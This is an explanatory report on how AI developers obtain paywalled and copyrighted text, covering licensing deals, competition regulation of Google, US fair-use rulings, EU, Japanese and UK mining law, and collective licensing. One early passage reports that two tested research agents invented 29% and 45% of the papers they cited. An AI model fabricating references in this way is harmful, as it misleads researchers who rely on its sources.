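Bloomberg's assistant, described earlier, draws on an archive that its models need not have trained on. AI tools might use paywalled journals in the same way. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) asked models to collect measurements of how calcium binds to a protein in heart muscle, many of them from papers of the 1980s. Given 18 of the papers and an expert's instructions, GPT-5.5 got 95.7% of the details right. When it had to find the papers itself, it found 38.9% of the 19 on the researchers' list and got 37.1% of the details right. The instructions also differed, but the missing papers probably caused most of the drop.

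Retrieval also makes it easier to check that a reference is real. In their call to open the literature, Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an audit of 1,814 references in papers written by an AI system that checks its sources. The audit found no invented references. But searching alone doesn't guarantee that references are real, as two of the seven research agents that Romanov and colleagues tested invented 29% and 45% of the papers they cited.

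The tools made mistakes even with full access. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools all 102 articles. Each tool identified the 18 that discuss the Spanish plume at length, but also wrongly included between 40% and 79% of the articles that mention it only in passing. Two experts, who did not know which tool had written which summary, found the summaries largely accurate but short on insight. The instructions may partly explain the lack of insight, because they penalised unsupported claims and never asked for interpretation. One summary described the plume as warm and moist, an error that appears in several of the articles, although the 1968 paper that first described the plume says the air is dry.

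Training on the field's journals might teach a model which descriptions experts trust, or what a term meant forty years ago, but none of these studies tested that. The electrocardiography study described earlier came closest, and in it, fine-tuning on the literature and retrieving from it gave similarly good results. A direct test would train a copy of a model on a publisher's archive, give the original model search access to the same archive, and ask both the same questions.

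A developer could buy retrieval rights from publishers for all its users. If users need their own subscriptions instead, retrieval most helps people whose universities already subscribe. A model trained on paywalled articles would give all its users some of their contents, but a researcher in Lagos without a subscription would have trouble checking its answers against the articles.

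## Licensing deals and who can afford them

A developer that wants all its users to get answers from paywalled articles can buy the rights from publishers, and since 2023 a handful of large companies have done so. Rob Kelly, a podcast host who once ran content licensing for the magazine company CMP Media, has logged 99 deals, discussed in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent publisher Man of Many, cites a narrower count of 50-odd deals, in which the labs committed roughly $3 billion to publishers. That averages about $60 million a deal, but Purcell says a few dozen global brands get most of the money.

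### Prices and terms

Companies keep most contracts secret, so the details below come from announcements and press reports. The last column lists other AI companies that have bought content from the same seller.

| Seller and buyer | Price | Length | Covers training? | Other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI (2024) | up to $250 million, partly in credits | 5 years | not public | Meta |
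| News Corp and Meta (2026) | up to $50 million a year | 3 years | not public | OpenAI |
| Condé Nast and Meta (2026) | not public | several years | not public | OpenAI |
| Associated Press and Anthropic (2026) | not public | not public | not public | OpenAI, Google |
| Le Monde and OpenAI (2024) | not public | not public | yes | Meta |
| Reddit and Google (2024) | $60 million a year | not public | yes | OpenAI |
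| HarperCollins and Microsoft (2024) | $5,000 a title | 3 years | yes | none known |
| Informa (Taylor & Francis journals) and Microsoft (2024) | over $10 million at first, then yearly payments | to 2027 | yes | contract allows them |

Condé Nast, which publishes Vogue and The New Yorker, is one of the latest publishers to sign an AI licensing deal. Its chief executive, Roger Lynch, disclosed the deal with Meta at an internal meeting, according to *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026). Meta had signed seven publisher deals in December 2025, including with CNN, Fox News and USA Today. Meta's AI assistant, Muse, can help people shop, and a consultant told Davies that Condé Nast's product journalism could be useful for that.

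Anthropic's deal with the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, looks much narrower. On November 3, 2026, the night of the US midterm elections, Claude answered questions about polling with current figures and credited the AP. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026), an Adweek report, describes the deal as the first time Anthropic had paid a digital news publisher for content. It mentions polling data but not election results or the AP's archive. As recently as August, media executives had said that Anthropic relied on fair use and had no plans for licensing deals.

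Sellers charge in different ways. People Inc., a magazine company, gives Meta what one of its executives calls "all-you-can-eat" access for a flat fee. The British newspaper group Reach has a usage-based deal that covers Amazon's Nova model and Alexa assistant, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026). The AP's 2023 contract with OpenAI reportedly lets the agency revisit its terms if another news organisation gets a better deal, according to *AI, press and licensing* (Burns, Watson and colleagues, 2024). That clause protects the AP but makes generous offers to other news organisations more expensive for OpenAI.

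Even the largest fees are small next to a big publisher's sales. If OpenAI and Meta both pay in full, News Corp receives up to $100 million a year, or $25 million a quarter. That is about 1% of the $2.28 billion in revenue it reported for its latest quarter, but it equals (before tax) about 12% of the quarter's $215 million net income. The articles already exist, so selling another copy costs little, and Kelly calls the money "gravy". OpenAI pays partly in credits for its own technology, so News Corp receives somewhat less cash than these figures suggest.

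### From training to retrieval

By Kelly's count, the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training. By September 2026, he estimated that roughly 40% to 50% of deals emphasised training, with retrieval catching up. A contract can include training without emphasising it, so the share of deals with training rights has probably fallen less than it seems.

Burns and colleagues at the research firm Enders Analysis argued in April 2024 that publishers had the most bargaining power over new articles, because a chatbot that answers questions about the news needs a steady supply of them. Any one publisher adds very little to a training corpus, they wrote, and Wikipedia is a free substitute for much of the factual content. Developers had also usually trained on a publisher's old articles before signing a deal.

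In some newer deals, companies provide text in exchange for access to customers. Yelp's agreement with OpenAI puts a button in ChatGPT's answers that lets someone looking for a plumber request a quote, which could lead to a sale for Yelp. Kelly expects The New York Times to settle its lawsuit against OpenAI on similar terms, with ChatGPT's answers offering its subscriptions, games and recipes for sale.

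Developers still want text for training. Purcell cites Cloudflare data that attributes 52% of crawler requests to AI training, up from 22% a year earlier. If developers are collecting more training text while fewer deals focus on it, they are probably getting much of it without paying. The shift in contracts may therefore reflect what developers believe they can take for free more than what they need for training.

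### How licences could shut out smaller developers

Christian Peukert and Kristelia García warn that licensing could concentrate AI in a few large companies. Both wrote for a symposium in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center.

Their argument starts with fixed costs. A developer has to negotiate with the rights-holder, check what the contract lets it do with the archive, and build the text into its systems. Much of this work costs about the same whether the developer has a thousand users or a hundred million.

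A contract can also prevent rivals from using the text. It may bar the publisher from licensing the archive to anyone else, but Peukert points out that volume discounts, early access or other preferential terms can have a similar effect. García adds that large AI companies can offer publishers privileged access to their best tools as part of the payment, which a start-up usually can't match.

Better text then speeds up the cycle described earlier between users and the data they generate, and extra subscriptions pay for more licences. Peukert argues that the market can eventually tip towards one firm, because newcomers have neither the users nor the archives. He expects some developers to leave the market, which would raise prices for users and lower the fees publishers can charge.

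### What one licence costs different buyers

This illustration uses invented budgets and assumes that a licence costs $50 million a year, the most that Meta reportedly pays News Corp, and that lawyers and engineers cost another $500,000 for each deal.

| | Large company | Start-up | University laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $20 billion | $100 million | $5 million |
| Licence fee as a share of budget | 0.25% | 50% | 1,000% |
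| Lawyers and engineers as a share of budget | 0.0025% | 0.5% | 10% |

The large company could buy 20 such licences for about 5% of its budget. The start-up would spend half its money on one, and the laboratory would need ten years' budget to pay for one year of a licence.

The illustration overstates the problem in one respect, because a publisher can charge different buyers different prices. Supplying another copy of an archive costs almost nothing, so News Corp might gain by selling a start-up access for $200,000 a year. At that price, the start-up would spend more than twice as much on lawyers and engineers as on the text, and those fixed costs would become the main obstacle. Smaller buyers can sometimes license a large archive. The publicly funded consortium behind Soofi S, the German model described earlier, licensed 193 million press articles.

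A publisher has less reason to offer a start-up a discount if the start-up might compete with the publisher's biggest customer, or if large buyers would hear about the low price and demand it too. A university that promises to use the text only for research is less of a threat, so it may get better terms, although those terms might stop it from releasing its model.

### Are the deals exclusive?

García describes OpenAI's agreements with Reddit, the AP and News Corp as exclusive, but all three sellers have also made deals with other AI companies. News Corp is the clearest counterexample because it signed with Meta in 2026, when its five-year agreement with OpenAI had about three years left. The AP's deals are weaker evidence because it sold part of its archive to OpenAI but different products to the others, a live feed to Google and polling data to Anthropic. Burns and colleagues had already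 inferred in 2024, from the modest size of most reported offers, that many deals were not exclusive. Some publishers were reportedly offered $1 million to $5 million a year.

A contract could still reserve one use for one buyer, such as live news in a voice assistant, without outsiders knowing. Sales to several companies also do little for a start-up if all the buyers are very large companies. The deals listed above support the argument about cost much more than the one about exclusive contracts.

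Neither Peukert nor García names a developer that a publisher turned away because of another company's contract. Anthropic's history suggests that a developer could become a leading lab without buying news, because Anthropic was one well before it paid the AP. But it had used copyrighted books, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a work, to settle claims from authors and publishers. A start-up that trained on the same books could not survive that bill, so legal risk may keep out more small developers than licence fees do.

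Missing out on licensed text also matters less if the text adds little to a model. The experiments described earlier suggest that a rival would lose little general ability in English without a newspaper's archive, but could fall further behind in medicine or drug design without private data from those fields.

A missing source can immediately make an assistant worse at answering questions about current events. An assistant without live polling data would have done this badly on election night, however good its training. But several news organisations report the same polls, so a developer that lost one supplier could usually find another.

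In a large field experiment, Peukert and colleagues found that personalised news recommendations lost their whole advantage in click-through rates after a day and a half without fresh data on each reader's clicks. Because the experiment tested data on readers' behaviour rather than the text of articles, it is weak evidence that a news archive loses value with age. It is better evidence for the part of the argument about users, since only a company with many readers can keep collecting their clicks.

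### Competition authorities turn to Google

Regulators have concentrated on Google, which already has publishers' pages because its crawler collects them for search. Google now uses these pages to write AI Overviews, summaries above the ordinary links, and to answer questions in AI Mode, which works like a chatbot. PPC Land's *European Commission opens probe into Google's AI content practices* cites research that found click-through rates 34.5% to 54.6% lower when a summary appeared. Penske Media, a US publisher, sued Google over these practices in September 2025.

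In December 2025 the EU opened its own investigation into Google. The European Commission's *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google* describes a concern that publishers could not refuse to appear in the AI answers without losing their place in Google Search, which many of them depend on for readers.

The Commission is also investigating YouTube, which Google owns. People who upload videos have to let Google train AI on their videos without payment, while YouTube's policies bar rival developers from training on the same videos. This is much closer to García's idea of exclusive access than any of the news deals, and Google got it without a licensing contract. The investigation was still open in late October 2026, and Google could face a fine of up to 10% of its global annual revenue.

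On June 3, 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers keep their pages out of its AI products while staying in ordinary search. According to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the order covers training, fine-tuning and the use of pages to support answers. Google may not demote publishers that opt out, and it must credit and link to those that stay in. It must also give publishers figures on how people engage with their content in the AI features.

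Some publishers asked the CMA to make Google use a separate crawler for AI, which they could block as they block OpenAI's GPTBot. Google called this an extreme remedy. The CMA decided that better controls would be effective and cost less, because Google's main crawler accounts for about half of all web crawling and duplicating it would be expensive for Google and for the sites it visits.

The CMA expects the order to help rival AI developers too, by "levelling the playing field on access to publisher content". If a newspaper opts out, Google must negotiate for its articles, as other companies do. The order does not require Google to pay, but the CMA says it may bring forward further measures "to ensure a fair exchange of value".

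Google introduced a worldwide opt-out on the same day. The Commission then sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether they would use it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*). A publisher that opts out keeps its articles out of the summaries but no longer appears in the part of the page that people increasingly see first. Google can often write the same answer from another outlet's report, so a newspaper gains little by refusing alone. It would have more bargaining power if many refused together or if it had a story no other outlet could match.

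French regulators have gone further on payment. Stanciuc's *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the country's competition authority required Meta to draw up a payment plan and resume negotiations with traditional media. A month later the press alliance Apig asked the authority to hold Google to its 2022 commitments on paying French publishers, according to Euronews' *Google AI summaries* (2026).

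On October 29, five other French publishing and digital marketing groups announced a complaint to the European Commission. They say they have gathered evidence since AI Overviews arrived in France in July, but they have not published the complaint or any figures for lost traffic (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*).

The EU also acted on the cycle from users to data in July 2026, when it ordered Google to share search data with competitors (Euronews, *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services*, 2026). Rival search engines and AI chatbots will get daily records for five years at prices tied to Google's costs, according to Rijo's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026). Google had tried to leave out more than 90% of the unique queries, which would have removed most of the unusual searches. A smaller search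 engine probably needs those most, since it already sees plenty of common ones.

None of these measures targets licences between AI developers and publishers. That fits the evidence on exclusivity, since Google's strongest advantages come from running its search engine and YouTube.

### Small publishers, individual authors and smaller languages

Purcell estimates that the archive of his publication, Man of Many, might sell for about $25, although its roughly 10,000 articles cost millions of dollars to produce. He bases this on the prices of Bright Data, a company that sells scraped web data and lists news articles from $250 per 100,000 records. He concludes that buyers price an archive against the cheapest substitute, not by what it cost to make.

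The $25 buys a scraped copy without the publisher's permission, so it is a low estimate of what a licence is worth. Purcell says US courts have found such scraping legal, but the 2024 cases he mentions, which Meta and X lost, were about collecting public data and did not decide whether a buyer may train on the articles. The comparison is also less damaging for a publisher whose paywall keeps crawlers out, because a scraper can't easily supply the same text.

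Scaling down from the public deals, Purcell estimates that a mid-size independent publisher could earn "low hundreds of thousands a year at best", and says the AI labs aren't approaching such publishers. Kelly also thinks mid-size publishers are in the worst position, because they have neither the lawyers of large publishers nor the advantage of small ones, which mostly want people to discover them. In 2024 Burns and colleagues expected AI companies to value local news less than good national reporting. They thought the UK's three largest local newspaper groups, which owned about 70% of titles, might still do slightly better because they could negotiate for many papers at once.

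Some small publishers have turned to intermediaries that promise a share of revenue. Man of Many has a 50% revenue-share arrangement with Gist.ai, a service run by the start-up ProRata. Kelly said in September that, as far as he knew, ProRata had not yet paid its publishers. Publishers that withhold their text may lose traffic. Purcell cites an analysis in which publishers that blocked all AI crawlers had about 23% fewer visits, though that figure alone doesn't show that blocking caused the drop.

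Individual writers often have no part in the negotiations. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for access to posts that Reddit's users wrote for free. Peukert says work by independent journalists, artists and community forums may be just as valuable for training, but it is harder to track and license. A developer that wanted a thousand freelancers' articles might have to sign a thousand contracts, each with its own fixed cost, and still get less text than one newspaper group could supply. Collective licences could reduce that cost.

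A publisher's language also affects whether it can sell a license. OpenAI signed with Le Monde and the Spanish group Prisa in March 2024 to bring French and Spanish news to ChatGPT. The Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial agreement in 2026, shortly after announcing a deal with Google. All three publish in languages with many millions of speakers. Peukert warns that languages with less commercial content could be underrepresented in training data.

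Norway has only about five and a half million people, which limits what a foreign company can earn there. Publishers' text added little to the Mímir models built on Mistral's weights. If the same is true of other multilingual models, a developer that already has a good one may want only the newspapers' latest stories.

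## Courts and laws on copyrighted and paywalled training text

A developer that can't afford a licence may still train on a text if the law allows copying without one. In the United States, this depends on fair use, and judges who have ruled on AI training have reached different results. They disagree about how much it matters where the developer got the text and what it built.

### The four fair-use factors

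A judge weighs four questions together, and no single answer settles the case. The first is whether the developer copied the work for a new purpose or for much the same purpose as the original. The second is whether the work is creative, like a novel, or mostly factual, like a news report. The third is how much of the work the developer copied, and the fourth is how much the copying damages the owner's ability to sell it.

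The purpose and market factors usually matter most. Lawyers call a use "transformative" if it gives the copied material a new purpose, as a search engine does when it copies books so that people can find words in them. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) in the New York Times case, the US Department of Justice predicts that the other two factors will play little part. Training copies whole works, but the department argues that what counts is how much text reaches the public.

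### Bartz v. Anthropic: bought books and pirated books

Three authors sued Anthropic over its use of books. In June 2025, Judge Alsup in San Francisco considered each use separately and ruled that training on the books was fair use and "spectacularly" transformative. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their books, and Alsup thought it unthinkable to charge people every time they draw on a book they have read.

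Alsup also found that scanning the printed books Anthropic had bought was fair use, because each scan replaced a paper copy that the company destroyed. But he held that keeping pirated downloads as a permanent library, including books Anthropic never trained on, was not fair use, and he ordered a trial.

US law sets damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Only about 480,000 books qualified, because many of the files were duplicates or had no timely copyright registration. A jury could therefore have awarded between $360 million and $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy the pirated files. It kept its models, and the authors gave it no licence for future training.

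Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer can train on a book without a licence if it buys a copy. At $20 for a second-hand copy, the books in Books3 would cost about $3.9 million before scanning, compared with the $980 million estimated earlier for licences. Buying copies greatly helps a mid-sized company but is still too expensive for most university laboratories. It helps less with newspaper archives and journals, because their publishers mostly sell access under contract rather than copies the buyer owns.

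### Kadrey v. Meta: harm to the market

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Chhabria of the same court decided a case that 13 authors had brought against Meta. He ruled for Meta because of the evidence and arguments in front of him, but wrote that developers "will generally need to pay copyright holders" for training material.

The authors argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but tests produced no more than 50 words from any of them. They also argued that Meta deprived them of licence fees, but Chhabria rejected this argument as circular. He thought their best argument was market dilution, the theory that AI-written books could crowd out human ones, but the authors had barely raised it and had no evidence for it. His ruling applies only to those 13 authors, and others could sue Meta with better evidence.

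The books' value to the model helped both sides. Chhabria accepted that a model learns more from a whole book than from half of one, so Meta had a good reason to copy entire works. But he dismissed the warning that a ruling against developers would stop the technology. He wrote that if books are as necessary as the companies claim, the companies will find a way to pay for them. A developer's own ablations can therefore help it explain why it copied so much, but they can also show what a licence would be worth.

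Chhabria and Alsup also differed on piracy. Chhabria treated Meta's downloads from shadow libraries as a step towards training, and so judged them by the purpose of the training. He left open a separate claim that Meta had uploaded pirated books to other people while downloading them. No appeals court has chosen between the two approaches, and neither ruling binds other judges.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross: a competing product

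Westlaw, a legal database that Thomson Reuters sells by subscription, adds "headnotes" to court opinions, short summaries of the points of law that an opinion decides. Anyone may copy the opinions, but Thomson Reuters owns the headnotes. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that answered a lawyer's question with passages from opinions, and it needed examples of questions with good and bad answers.

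ABA Journal reported that Westlaw refused Ross a licence because Ross was a competitor. A contractor, LegalEase, then wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the writers labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". They based thousands of the questions on headnotes, and the "great" answer was usually the passage that Westlaw had linked to that headnote. Ross's software learned from the work of Westlaw's editors which passages answer which questions, although its users never saw a headnote.

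On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled against Ross in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026). Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had advertised its product as a competitor to Westlaw's at similar prices, and some law firms had switched. The judge described Ross's use as "minimally transformative at best", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), because training was only an intermediate step towards a rival legal-research service.

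This is the first ruling by a US appeals court on AI training. It favours owners of specialist archives over companies that want to use those archives to compete with them. It could affect a start-up that trains a medical assistant on a paywalled reference work for doctors, even if the assistant never quotes it. General chatbots have a better defence, since few of their uses overlap with any single source. Unlike chatbots, Ross's software did not generate text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court emphasised this, although copyright lawyers expect others to test the reasoning in generative AI cases soon.

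The ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, but not Stein's court in New York. Delaware is especially important because many technology companies are incorporated there and publishers can sue them there. On December 2, the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case, and Ross plans to ask the Supreme Court to take it, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*.

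Ross can gain little from an appeal. It shut down in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit Thomson Reuters had filed against it in 2020, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). A small developer may have to close years before a court decides whether it did anything wrong.

### The New York Times against OpenAI and Microsoft

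In March 2025 Stein let the Times's main copyright claims proceed and dismissed some others (Bloomberg Government, *New York Times Copyright Claims Advance in OpenAI Lawsuit*, 2025). In August 2026 he stopped the newspapers from alleging that Microsoft was more deeply involved in training OpenAI's models, because they had raised the allegation too late (Whitford, *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers*, 2026).

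On September 4, OpenAI, Microsoft and the news publishers all asked Stein for summary judgment, which decides an issue without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. He had not ruled by early December 2026. The publishers' motion covers only training, so even if they won it, their complaint about ChatGPT's answers would remain.

At the minimum of $750 each, damages for the publishers' 10.8 million articles would come to $8.1 billion. OpenAI disputes the ownership and registration of millions of the articles, and whether damages should apply to each one. The law counts all the parts of a compilation as one work, so Stein might decide that damages apply to each newspaper issue rather than each article. The Times has published about 35,000 daily issues since 1928, so counting by issue would cut its minimum to about $26 million. OpenAI could easily pay that sum, which would be beyond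 the means of a start-up.

### What the unsealed documents add

On September 17, 2026, the court unsealed internal messages and testimony from OpenAI and Microsoft. Davies and Guaglione report that Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, wrote that the company's products are "largely substitutive, period" and an "existential threat" to publishers. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that people now get information from a chatbot without visiting the source. By Microsoft's own figures, click-through rates to the Times's and Daily News's websites were 83% to 93% lower from its Copilot chatbot than from ordinary Bing search.

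Those remarks are strong evidence that chatbots take readers from publishers. But Copilot fetches current articles to write its answers, so the click-through figures mainly measure the effect of retrieval, and they compare people who may have been asking for different things. The remarks hurt OpenAI much more if Stein follows the Third Circuit and judges training by the product it leads to. If he considers training separately, as Alsup did, most of the remarks are relevant to a different claim.

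Greg Brockman's messages relate more directly to training. He praised the models' ability to predict news text and called them "excellent at news" and "very good at any news task". The messages support the publishers' argument that the models learned to do a newspaper's work, but they don't show how much of that skill came from the publishers' articles or from paywalled text.

Lawyers disagree about how much this evidence weakens OpenAI's fair use defense. Alan Chapell, a privacy consultant, told Digiday that Turley's statement "likely eviscerates the fair use defense". Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* that another lawyer called the documents damaging but not decisive, since courts have still found some training transformative.

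The publishers also allege that OpenAI bypassed their paywalls, and no court has ruled on this. OpenAI denied it in an October 23 brief, which PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises. OpenAI argues that it used data from Common Crawl, whose crawler follows robots.txt, and filtered out the publishers' domains with a blocklist. It also denies fine-tuning GPT-3 on the New York Times Annotated Corpus. The allegation and the denial may partly concern different acts. A developer that downloads an archive has not itself bypassed a paywall, even if the archive contains subscriber-only text, and a blocklist of domains doesn't remove copies on other sites.

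### The government's argument for OpenAI

The Department of Justice told Stein that training is a separate use from anything a chatbot later writes, and that it harms no market because it shows nothing to the public. The government rejects Chhabria's theory of market dilution. As a teenager, Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked, and the government argues that under Chhabria's theory she would have owed him money every time she published. A publisher could reply that Didion was one writer, while a model can produce competing text for millions of people at once. The government answers that Congress should decide whether new technology calls for new rules.

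It also argues that only the largest technology companies might have the capital to pay licence fees, and that most of the money would go to old media companies with large archives. On this view, fair use would favour small developers. But they would still have to get the text, and the government accepts that publishers can charge for access to paywalled and real-time content even if training is fair. So if OpenAI won, large companies could still outbid small ones for access.

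Stein is free to reject the brief. It covers only training, not how a developer collected its data, so it takes no position on piracy. It was filed four weeks before the Ross ruling, so it doesn't address the Third Circuit's reasoning.

### Why a paywall can matter apart from copyright

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law of 1998, prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. A publisher can sue over the circumvention as well as over the copy made afterwards. Damages run from $200 to $2,500 for each act, so a developer that got past a paywall a million times could owe at least $200 million. US appeals courts disagree about whether circumvention is illegal when the copying that follows would be lawful, so a developer could win on fair use and still lose on this claim.

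Whether getting past a paywall counts as circumvention depends largely on how the paywall works. A crawler that forges a subscriber's login has circumvented an access control. If the paywall is only a script in the reader's browser, a crawler that saves the page may not have bypassed anything, and the law on this is unsettled. A developer could also buy a subscription and copy articles through it. In 2004 a federal judge in New York held that using a valid password without permission was not circumvention, though other courts may disagree.

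The developer in that last example may still have broken its subscription contract. The Times's terms of service have barred the use of its articles for AI training since August 2023. But contract claims have their own limits. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, not a developer that found the text in Common Crawl. Judges may also throw out a contract claim that only repeats a copyright claim, as the federal appeals court in New York did in 2022 in the lyrics site Genius's suit accusing Google of copying its transcriptions. Damages usually cover the publisher's loss, which may be close to the price of a licence.

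Thomson Reuters accused Ross of infringing copyright and also of interfering with a contract, because LegalEase had used Westlaw under subscription terms. These rules protect publishers with a strict paywall and clear terms more than bloggers who post everything for free. They also favour developers who license access or already hold old copies over newcomers who have to start collecting now.

### The European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom

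Other countries have written specific rules for text and data mining, which means copying works in order to analyse them with software. The table gives the position for a company that trains a commercial model:

| | Can it train without permission? | Can a publisher refuse? | Must it have lawful access to the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Often, if a court finds fair use | Only through access controls and contracts, if training is fair use | Judges disagree |
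| European Union | Yes, unless the owner has opted out | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Usually | No general opt-out | The exception doesn't state this condition |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes, by withholding a licence | Yes, even for exempt research |

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work mine it for text and data unless the owner has opted out, which for online works must be done in a machine-readable way. A newspaper can opt its articles out of commercial training, but a developer may keep copies it lawfully made before the opt-out for as long as it needs them for mining. This favours companies that crawled the web early. Universities and other research organisations have a separate exception that publishers can't override, even by contract. A university that subscribes to a paywalled journal can therefore mine it for research, but a start-up with the same subscription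 may not be allowed to.

The exception doesn't necessarily cover text that a model memorises. The music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI, and in November 2025 a Munich court ruled against the company because its models had stored and could reproduce German song lyrics.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they trained them, to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data. On the official template, companies list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content, while smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A newspaper might learn from the list that a developer had crawled its site, but not which articles the developer took or whether it collected copies from elsewhere. Complying costs little compared with training a large model, and the summaries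 should help publishers decide whom to approach or sue.

Japan is more permissive. Since 2019 its Copyright Act has allowed anyone, including companies, to copy works for data analysis if the purpose is not to enjoy the ideas or feelings they express. The exception doesn't apply where copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. In its guidance, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs gives the example of a database sold for data analysis, which a developer can't copy for that use without paying. The agency also warns developers against knowingly collecting from pirate sites. The law favours small developers, who can use the open web without dealing with opt-outs or licences, but it still protects publishers that sell archives for training.

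British law allows text and data mining without a licence only for non-commercial research by someone with lawful access. In December 2024 the government proposed, as its preferred option, an exception with an opt-out, much like the EU's. Writers, musicians and publishers opposed it strongly. By March 2026 the government no longer had a preferred option, and it left the law unchanged.

A country's strict rule on training applies only to copying done there. Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, in London but dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court also rejected Getty's argument that the model itself was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the UK, and Getty later won permission to appeal. If that ruling stands, a foreign company can train abroad and sell its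 model to British customers, while a start-up that trains in Britain needs licences. The rule would help British publishers much less than it seems to and would mostly disadvantage British developers.

### Shadow libraries and developers out of reach

US companies now take a serious risk if they download from shadow libraries. After Alsup's ruling, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over past downloads, and OpenAI may face similar claims. According to Particle News' *Judge lets authors' download and output claims proceed against OpenAI*, Stein refused to strike the authors' claim that downloading the books was an infringement in itself. OpenAI could therefore win on training and still owe damages for using Library Genesis. Anthropic could afford its settlement because investors were giving it many times that amount.

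Chinese developers face less legal risk than American ones. In a 2024 paper on its DeepSeek-VL model, DeepSeek listed about 860,000 English and 180,000 Chinese e-books from Anna's Archive, a shadow library. The library's operators claimed in early 2025 that they had given about 30 companies, most of them in China, fast access to the collection. They were campaigning for looser copyright laws, so they had a reason to exaggerate. China's rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, require developers to use lawful sources and respect intellectual property, so the difference is mainly in enforcement. An American author could sue a Chinese company in the US but would struggle to collect damages if the company had few assets there.

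The Department of Justice uses this problem to argue for fair use, because mandatory licences would put US companies at a disadvantage against rivals in countries that do not consistently respect US copyright. A fair-use ruling would remove only part of this disadvantage, because under Alsup's reasoning a US company would still have to buy its books, though that costs little for a company of Anthropic's size. Scientific journals are much harder to buy, because publishers sell them by subscription. A developer that ignores copyright can get the papers in bulk from shadow libraries and train on them at almost no cost, while a US rival needs a contract with each publisher.

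## Proposals for sharing access more widely

A developer that wants to train lawfully on newspapers and scientific journals may need a contract with each publisher, and only large companies can afford many such contracts. A single licence covering thousands of publishers, whether voluntary or required by law, would remove most of the negotiation. Other proposals would expand the pool of text that anyone may use, let owners train part of a model without handing over their data, or require developers to disclose the sources of their training data.

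### The collective that licensed Yahoo

The Internet Licensing Collective (ILC) wants to collect fees for text that AI systems use and share them among its members, as the non-profit ASCAP does for music. Bars in the United States pay societies such as ASCAP instead of negotiating with every songwriter whose music they play. Doug Leeds, a former chief executive of Ask.com, and Eckart Walther, who co-created the RSS standard for web feeds, founded the ILC as the RSL Collective. It relaunched under its new name on November 12, 2026, with more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms, according to Schwartz's *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (2026).

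Its first customer is Yahoo, for Scout, a search tool that answers questions with AI. Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, reports that Yahoo pays a blanket fee based on "demand-side revenue", which presumably means what Scout earns. Leeds would not say how large the fee is. In return, Yahoo can access the members' pages without negotiating with them individually.

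The collective then divides the fee by use. Deck (2026), quoting Guaglione's article, says the rules consider how much of a publisher's content goes into an answer and whether the answer credits the publisher. An article that an AI tool uses only to check a fact might earn less than election results that it displays under the Associated Press's name. The collective keeps its running costs to 10% or less, according to *非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー* (久遠, 2026). Publishers join for free, choose which licences to take part in, and may still sign their own deals.

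Suppose an AI search company earns $100 million a year and pays 15% of it to the collective. After running costs of 10%, $13.5 million would remain, or $4,500 for each of 3,000 members if they shared it equally. Payment by use would give large publishers much more than that and most others much less. A start-up with revenue of $1 million would owe $150,000 at the same rate, for text it would otherwise need thousands of contracts to license.

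The 15% is the low end of an estimate by Mather Economics, an analytics firm that works for publishers. Its report, published on the day of the launch, estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. The estimate relies partly on scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's loss to the amount of training text. Those formulas describe the value of all text together, including free text, so they are weak evidence of what a developer would pay for the collective's share.

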